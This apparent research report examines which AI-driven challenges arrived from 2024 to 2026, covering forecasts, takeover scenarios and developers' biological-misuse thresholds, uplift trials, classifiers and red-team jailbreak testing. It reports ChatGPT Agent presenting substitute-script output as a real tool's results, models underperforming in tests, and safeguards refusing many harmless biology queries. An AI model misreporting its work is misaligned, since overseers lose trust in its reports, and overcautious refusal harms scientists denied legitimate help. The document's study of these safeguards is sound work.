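# Which AI-driven societal challenges have begun to arrive: the evidence from 2024 to 2026

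## Which challenges were expected first, and what counts as arrival

Researchers who study rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to bring large social problems, including mass persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons, job loss and the concentration of power. Many expect some of these problems to arrive well before others. Since 2023, academics, company heads and the British government have each proposed a sequence in which they expect AI-driven challenges to arrive. Some of these sequences are now old enough to compare with events.

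Several of them are tied to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case for one on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power behind the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, better algorithms add a factor of about three each year, and improvements after the main training add perhaps another factor of three. Combined, that is more than a thirtyfold increase each year. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive work as humans, the combined total starts to grow far faster than before, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. They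 calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents the opposing worldview, in which no such "fast takeoff" happens. Several of the problems matter either way, since hacking or propaganda with AI would do damage even if AI advanced slowly.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development whose handling significantly affects how well the future goes. In a footnote, they specify that decisions about the development must change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%, on a scale from immediate painless extinction to a fully moral and cooperative civilisation. Nobody can measure that quantity, so their list of ten headings rests on judgement.

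- AI takeover: AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests take control from people.
- Highly destructive technologies: new bioweapons, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build weapons atom by atom.
- Power-concentrating mechanisms: automated armies or a runaway economic lead let one country, company or person dominate.
- Value lock-in mechanisms: surveillance and permanently loyal AI let a regime fix its values for a very long time.
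- AI agents and digital minds: societies need rules for AI systems that act on their own, and a view on whether any of them deserve moral consideration.
- Space governance: whoever first seizes resources beyond Earth may keep the advantage.
- New competitive pressures: rivalry rewards those who cut corners on safety, and AI opens new routes to blackmail.
- Epistemic disruption: AI changes how people reason together, for the worse through mass persuasion and for the better through fact-checking and forecasting.
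- Abundance: very large gains in wealth, which their owners may or may not share.
- Unknown unknowns: developments that nobody has yet imagined.

The list has no separate headings for cyberattack and job loss. It includes cyberattack mainly as a way to capture an automated army, and the declining value of human labour as one cause of economic concentration. The list covers what might matter most over the long run, and is a poor guide to what newspapers would report first.

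### Why the order matters

A sceptic might answer that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could handle these challenges for us. If it is hostile, it takes over and the other challenges cease to matter. If it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend, people can leave the other challenges to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that this argument is sometimes right. For example, a chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today gains little if AI will soon search far faster.

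MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that nobody can leave a problem to a capable, trustworthy AI if the problem comes before the AI does. For example, AI good enough to damage public reasoning may well exist before AI good enough to help govern the damage. A faction could also use AI of moderate ability to take over a country or an AI company. It would then control the stronger AI that came later, so no one else could ask that AI to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of human takeovers of this kind to come before the danger of takeover by AI itself, because AI systems can seize power more easily with the help of willing humans who already hold some. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't establish a date or whether persuasion, hacking or biological weapons will come earlier still.

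In this argument, an "early" challenge is one that arrives before the AI that could deal with it, not necessarily before other challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse name AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentration of power and epistemic disruption as candidates. They expect nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences to arrive late, and see limited value in preparing for them now.

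A challenge that is expected to arrive late can still require work now. States are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and treaties take years to negotiate. Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it.

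Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another reason to care about the order in which AI-driven changes arrive in its essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). Early changes affect every later problem because they alter who holds power, what tools people have and how they think about AI. People might also change the order deliberately by speeding up technologies that would help with later problems.

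*The Order of AI Risks Matters*, a short commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation in April 2023, makes the same argument more bluntly. It argues that once AI outdoes every human expert, while still well short of superintelligence, firms can copy it into billions of artificial workers. The resulting upheaval would hit the institutions that people need for managing whatever comes next. The commentary therefore places economic and institutional breakdown before superintelligence.

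### Forecasts from 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee roughly when he expected different AI risks to arrive. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) listed concerns about privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy, misinformation and propaganda as present or imminent. In two to three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026), he expected AI that people could misuse for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology, and that might shift the balance of power between nations. He placed highly autonomous systems further off, and warned that people might fail to control them, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole. He noted that effects on employment do not fit a single period and would probably take a different form in each.

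Some evidence supported the biological part of the forecast. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the harder steps in producing a biological weapon, which require specialist knowledge missing from textbooks and Google. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. From this, Amodei extrapolated a "substantial risk" that models two or three years later would fill in all the missing pieces if developers added no safeguards. That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because if developers do add safeguards and no attack follows, the outcome won't show whether he was right about the danger. He also thought similar misuse was possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains, but did not say which would come first.

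On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to outdo humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes but did not elaborate, as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted. Altman said which ability would come first, but not when, or how to tell that it had arrived. "Superhuman" might mean more persuasive than an ordinary person, than a skilled campaigner, or than anyone who has ever lived, and the evidence could satisfy the weakest of these definitions long before the strongest. Altman returned to the subject in October 2025, saying in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that accidental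 persuasion by AI worried him more than intentional takeover did.

In 2023 the British government produced a shorter-range forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew partly on intelligence assessments. It was one part of a three-part report described in the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The forecast rated digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, as the most likely to appear by 2025 and the most damaging. It predicted that risks to political systems would grow to be as significant as the digital ones, and that physical risks would probably rise as organisations built generative AI into infrastructure.

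The analysts gave percentage ranges for their probability terms, which makes this forecast easier to check. They thought it "unlikely" (25–35%) that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. They thought it almost certain (95–100%) that dependence on physical supply chains would still hinder terrorists who wanted to use generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. They described experiments in finding software flaws as much less mature than AI-written phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious code.

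The three forecasts rank different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Altman compared two abilities of AI. The British analysts ranked risks by likelihood and impact over about eighteen months. Amodei sorted risks by time horizon and drew the senators' attention to the medium-term ones, where he saw the best combination of severity and time to act.

### Sequences from 2025 and 2026

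The most detailed sequence of expected challenges is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month.

- Late 2025: OpenBrain's newest internal model is a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons, though the company has trained it to refuse.
- Early 2026: AI assistants make the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster.
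- Late 2026: AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil.
- February 2027: China steals the weights of a stronger model, the numbers that make up the trained system.
- March to June 2027: AI fully automates coding, and algorithmic progress reaches ten times its normal speed.
- September 2027: a model better than any human at AI research turns out to be working against the company.
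- October 2027: a whistleblower tells the press, the public turns on the company, and the government tightens its control.

In this scenario, hacking and help with biological weapons come first, as side effects of the training that makes a model good at coding and browsing the web. Mass persuasion appears later, in August 2027 as a worry inside the White House and again in October as one of several abilities described in the leaked material.

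Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, so the first three entries are the fair ones to test. They later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for fully automated coding by a year and a half. The order they forecast could still hold even if the dates slip.

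In December 2025, Forethought sketched three possible paths without picking one. In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very fast progress, so AGI arrives in a world much like the present one. In a turbocharged economy, AI carries out increasingly ambitious tasks, growth rises across many sectors, and many people lose their jobs before the intelligence explosion begins. On the epistemics-first path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Systems that can do large tasks independently are then added to an infrastructure that people already rely on.

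On the first path, outsiders would see little in employment figures or politics before an abrupt change inside AI companies. On the second, the early signs are economic, and on the third they appear in search engines, social platforms and offices where people consult AI before they decide. Forethought doubts that planners should prepare only for the first, silent path, because technologies seldom improve in a single leap and existing AI seems close to what large changes would require. It leans towards expecting early changes in reasoning and coordination, but it is more confident that the question of order matters than that its answer is right.

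For judging order, Forethought suggests five factors:

- technical requirements, meaning what abilities each change needs and whether a shorter route exists;
- attention and investment, including any social or political resistance;
- the time from a working technology to a changed world;
- comparison, meaning whether one technology's existence makes it likely that another exists too;
- deliberate effort to bring one change forward.

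These factors help explain why several forecasters expected AI-enabled cyberattacks before biological ones. An attacker can use an AI-written hacking tool the same day, whereas a would-be bioterrorist with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The same factors are harder to apply to persuasion. Text is easy to produce and quick to spread, but nobody knows in advance how much a message will sway people who have reasons to distrust it.

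Amodei has revised the order in which he expects these challenges to arrive. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. The most capable AI could therefore arrive before most of the job losses, the reverse of what the Foundation for American Innovation had proposed. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that serious cyber risks had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. Only the last two are forecasts, since he was writing after Anthropic had seen what its model Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

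Ranking AI risks by severity does not show which will arrive first. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panel members answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They put dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information among the most severe. Because the estimates for all 18 cover the same five years, a good deal of overlap seems likely.

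### The view that the problems will not queue

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a model in which AI causes several distinct harms, the harms interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result could be a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The main mechanism is that society loses its capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can weaken the social contract. Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain, where it left health services with little to spare at the peaks. Wealthy people who can buy protection have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

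Harms can also reinforce one another in a loop. In Bales's example, disinformation damages how a society functions, unemployment rises, and people grow alienated, which makes them easier to deceive.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately looks at scenarios that go badly, and he concedes that interactions can also help, for example when a dramatic accident prompts careful regulation. He also assumes, at least at the start, that change stays slow enough for humans to keep up and that no single actor dominates the world. His model therefore fits a gradual transition better than the final months of *AI 2027*.

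Others who propose sequences accept part of this. The UK government analysts expected risks to compound one another. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of its essay, concedes in a footnote that the changes will often run in parallel and will seldom be discrete events, but says it is still useful to ask when each passes some important threshold. That compromise seems right. Cyberattacks and job losses can overlap for years and still have begun in a definite order, though that order depends on where the threshold is set for each. If Bales is right about capacity, whichever begins first affects how well people cope with the other.

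### Four kinds of evidence

It is hard to say when a gradual change has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem for the intelligence explosion and suggest agreeing on a trigger point beforehand, such as the day when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Nobody has agreed on such triggers for the social challenges. A more modest approach is to distinguish the stages between an AI capability and the harm it may cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attempts this systematically, mapping the steps from an initial hazard to the eventual harm for six risks, including cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction.

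Four kinds of evidence are enough for the cases from 2024 to 2026. To see how the four kinds differ, suppose that a new AI model can forge property deeds.

Measured capability is what an AI system, or people using it, can do in a test. For example, a university might ask volunteers to forge deeds and give the results to land-registry clerks. Suppose the clerks catch 80 of 100 forgeries made with ordinary software and the internet, but only 30 of 100 made with an AI model. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources. This test would not show whether criminals have started using the model to forge deeds.

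A developer's declaration is a company's public statement that its model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in the company's own safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a company might announce that it can no longer rule out that its model would give forgers serious help, and start blocking requests for help with forgery. The company knows its model better than outsiders do, but it wrote the threshold itself. It may also make the declaration out of caution before its tests are conclusive, or to advertise how powerful the model is.

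Attempted use means that someone has tried to do harm with AI, whether or not it worked. An example would be police finding that a gang used the model to submit twelve false deeds, all of which the registry rejected. Such evidence is found only where someone is monitoring for it. If the gang had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer would have had no logs to give the police.

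Demonstrated harm requires a victim and evidence that AI caused the harm. Suppose a family loses its house to a forged deed, and investigators establish that the gang responsible could not have produced it without an AI model. Causation is the harder part to prove. If the gang had forged deeds just as well by hand for years, the family has still suffered a crime, but the case for blaming AI is weak.

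The four need not come in that order. Harm can appear before anyone has tested for it, and a company can declare a threshold based on limited measurements. Not all four fit challenges without a culprit. For jobs, the nearest thing to attempted use is an employer giving AI work that staff used to do, and demonstrated harm means job losses that economists can separate from the effects of interest rates or a slump in one industry.

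The forecasts also differ in what evidence would confirm them. Altman's remark on persuasion and Amodei's 2023 warning about biology are claims about capability, which a good experiment could confirm even if no one had been harmed. The British ranking concerns attacks and their effects. *AI 2027* predicts both capability and effects, with hacking ability in late 2025 and job losses a year later. A forecaster can be right about capability but wrong about harm by several years, so this report compares the forecasts with events only after presenting the cases, in "The order observed compared with the orders proposed".

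## Safeguards against biological misuse switched on in 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under safeguards they had reserved for AI able to help non-experts make biological weapons. Anthropic did so on 22 May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code to complete tasks. Both companies called the step precautionary, and neither said its model had definitely reached that level of capability. These are heavily hedged statements by the developers themselves, so their value as evidence depends on the tests behind them.

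### How a capability threshold works

A company first sets a threshold by describing an ability that it would consider dangerous. Testing that ability directly would mean asking people to make a weapon, so the company chooses substitute tests and sets cut-off scores for them. It then judges from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. If so, the company's policy requires particular safeguards before release.

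In the system card for the Claude 4 models, the technical report released with them, Anthropic distinguishes tests that show a model is below a threshold from tests that show it has reached one. Showing that a model is below the threshold is easier. A low score on basic questions about laboratory work is enough, because a model that fails them is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. But a model can do well on written questions and still be little use to someone at a laboratory bench. To show that it has reached the threshold, a company needs consistent success on realistic tasks, and usually trials with human participants.

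A model can therefore score too high for the company to rule out that it has reached the threshold, but too low to confirm that it has. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so they apply in this case.

Anthropic's threshold was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) defines it as covering models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic STEM background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Reaching the threshold triggers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

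OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called High capability. A model reaches it in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means the help goes beyond what the person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the tools of 2023 as its baseline.

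Both definitions refer to people with some scientific training but no expertise in weapons. OpenAI's leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the company was studying separately. OpenAI also defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company gave a number for "significantly" or "meaningful".

Each policy also has a higher level. Anthropic's ASL-4 covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making one without human involvement. OpenAI committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, both companies said their models were below these levels.

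### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made part of this decision before it had the test results. It had found the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below CBRN-3 to release under ordinary safeguards, but had seen some improvement on tests related to weapons. After that launch, it decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not the model turned out to need it. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. The fact that ASL-3 was in force on 22 May is therefore weak evidence about Claude Opus 4's capabilities, and the test results are stronger evidence.

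The most informative test was a planning trial. Anthropic hired outside participants through two contracting firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, so that refusals would not hide how much the model could help. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

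The control group scored 25% on average, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 times in an earlier round. Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while five times or more would create significant additional risk.

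Opus 4 was thus on the acceptable side of the lower cut-off. Anthropic still concluded that the result was too close for it to rule the threshold out, and the size of the trial supports that reading. The groups were small, and the reported margin on both averages was 13 percentage points either way. Had the control group averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of nearly 2.9. The upper cut-off has a different problem. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so no model could have reached five. (Anthropic also listed an alternative upper mark, a raw uplift of 0.8.)

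Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic also described written trials as a substantially weaker test than real conditions, in which a person needs materials, persistence and practical skill. The trial shows that the model helped people write better plans, but not whether anyone could have carried one out.

Other tests gave a mixed picture.

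| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
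| Evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Full success on at least one case | No full success |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

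These results support Anthropic's statement but little beyond it. One virology score was above the mark for ruling the threshold in, but the score on weapons questions was well below its mark and slightly below that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people had graded them by hand. The clearest finding was the gap between Opus 4 and its predecessor in the planning trial.

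Most of the misuse safeguards target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Anthropic reasoned that someone trying to make a weapon would need help many times over a long period, so a single answer that slipped through would be of little use. The company did not try to block isolated facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if it involves a narrow range of harmful biology. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly harmless, then trained the classifiers on AI-generated conversations of each kind. Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and watches forums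 and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. It exempts vetted organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct.

The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. It has more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on outgoing data that make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

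Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still described the step as precautionary and reported that the company had applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI had prepared the public for a similar step. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that its executives expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk level of the company's framework for biology. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

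ChatGPT Agent came a month later. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway, because its recent models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that each small gain might look minor, but several in a row could take a model past the threshold without any single release standing out. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it means that the date of the declaration partly reflects when OpenAI decided to stop letting small gains pass.

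The outside assessment that most directly addressed the question came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds many of the tests AI developers use. Eight of its staff tested a version of ChatGPT Agent that would not refuse harmful requests. They judged it better than o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, on tasks that benefit from finding and comparing several sources, and roughly equal to o3 on other tasks.

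SecureBio gave ChatGPT Agent 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. The agent did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but its behaviour had apparently changed during testing and it was answering after only a few seconds of thought. In another task, it could not run some biology software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

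SecureBio's testers thought the agent's ability to search mattered. Two experienced virologists who spent about ten hours with it found it better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and at handling multi-part requests in one go. "Much like o3" is thus a fair summary of the agent's knowledge, but it understates how convenient the agent was to use.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to try the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. They thought less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts worried more about persistent, resourceful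 novices than casual ones.

OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, have several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether those contain dangerous help. These checks cover all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

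OpenAI published error rates for these checks. The fast classifier caught 96% of conversations about biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 attempts to get round the protections, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind them or decided on review that the content was allowable. In 40 hours of testing, the research organisation FAR.AI found three more weaknesses, each of which got past some but not all of the layers.

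### Objections to the thresholds

The most common complaint is that the definitions are vague, since words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" could justify almost any decision. Developers can reply that their tests have numerical cut-offs, such as 2.8 times, which leave less room for argument. But Anthropic's Claude 4 decisions still depended on judgement. Opus 4 scored below the cut-off yet received the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, inside the range where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, and the company ruled out, on the evidence as a whole, that it had reached the threshold. Both decisions seem defensible, but a less careful company could use the same discretion to explain away a bad result.

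Each company also sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the scores for a product it sells. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outsiders, including Deloitte, SecureBio and FAR.AI, and published much that they could have kept private. But none of those outsiders could stop a release, and both companies withheld some details because attackers might use them.

Commercial pressure could discourage a company from making a declaration, because the safeguards require extra computing and their classifiers frustrate scientists by blocking harmless questions. Competition adds to the pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce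 the change publicly.

It is also hard to compare one company's results with another's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both used virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, but their results were on different scales. Anthropic used the strictest form of the test, in which a model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect one, and compared its models with an expert average of 22.1%. OpenAI compared its own with a human average of 40%. By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted SecureBio's preferred scoring and the 22.1% figure, which narrowed this gap, but nobody has done the same for the planning trial.

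Written tests may not measure danger at all. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* noted that models had quickly passed human experts and approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests. A test that every new model passes can no longer rule out danger, and a near-perfect score does not show that a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

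Anthropic accepted much of this and described a small laboratory pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out basic, harmless procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. This suggested to the company that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts assume. The pilot had too few people and used procedures too simple to settle the matter. Larger independent trials, covered in the next section, have since tested novices in real laboratories.

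### Later models and rewritten policies

Both companies have since kept their biological safeguards on stronger models. In biology, though, the wording of their declarations has barely changed.

Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the new policy lists some commitments that Anthropic will keep whatever its competitors do. One is to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

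Anthropic now calls those thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 closely resembles the old CBRN-3 but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches this threshold if it can do the work of the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

The wording of CB-2 dates from 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier text focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification. In June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under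 the older wording, that capability might have been enough to cross the threshold.

This was a stronger statement than either company had made in 2025, and Anthropic acted on it. Its strongest model comes in a version without safeguards, called Mythos, and a public version, called Fable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company worried that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The launch restrictions were a large change from the 2025 safeguards, which had blocked a narrow range of content, and students and biologists bore much of the burden.

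In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it was still difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, the lower threshold, and that it had treated earlier models as passing it as a precaution. Anthropic was more confident that the model had not crossed CB-2, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

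One exercise in that assessment does suggest how far the models had come. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with a specialist in using AI and given 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one of the other teams outscored one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it impossible without the model. The exercise was tiny and concerned defence, but it bears directly on whether AI can replace scarce expertise.

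Outsiders have questioned how Anthropic reached its conclusion on CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that most of the case rests on the model's failures in sessions with human testers, where it lacked judgement and original ideas. These failures are harder for outsiders to check than a score on a fixed test. However, Anthropic had few better options, because models now score too high on many fixed tests for the results to be informative.

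OpenAI's position has changed even less. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the company again treated its new model as High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed three of the four cut-offs for High, though OpenAI thought two of those tests might have become too easy to be useful. Astra scored 56% on the virology troubleshooting questions, above the 31% that would place a human expert in the top fifth. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% that marked the top fifth of experts. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It also concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, since the model did not exceed the threshold on any of the four tests for that level.

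In the same document, OpenAI states that Astra meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which shows that the company is willing to make a firm declaration when it has the evidence. Much of the hesitation about biology exists because nobody can watch a novice make a biological weapon with AI the way a tester can watch a model break into a computer.

Better safeguards have also made models' biological capabilities harder to measure. Astra refused more of the biology questions than earlier models did. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it estimates the most a model could do, which raised Astra's virology score from 56% to 63%. Anthropic avoids part of the problem by testing versions without safeguards, but it reported that even these sometimes refused or underperformed.

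The concern extends beyond these two companies. By July 2025, Anthropic had found some reference to biological risk in every safety framework that leading developers had published. But a framework is only a promise to act, and it does not show that a model has reached a threshold. The behaviour of other developers' released models is better evidence of what those developers do.

### Refusals after release

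System cards describe a model's safeguards around launch, but developers can tighten or loosen those safeguards later without releasing a new model. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) set out to measure these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by biologists with doctorates.

The prompts fall into three tiers. The first covers the most dangerous material, a narrow range of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The third covers harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary with risky research. SecureBio scores each model on the share of prompts in the two risky tiers that it refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

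In SecureBio's first repeat tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74% of the risky prompts, up from 46%. At first the model itself had declined or deflected. Later, almost all the refusals came from a filter outside the model, so Google had apparently added a filter or made an existing one stricter.

Regular tracking began in October 2026 with models from ten developers. Most scores stayed level over the first month, with two exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 57% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. Anthropic had made its filters less restrictive, apparently with little loss of safety. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 on risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the month, though it was already answering nearly all the harmless prompts.

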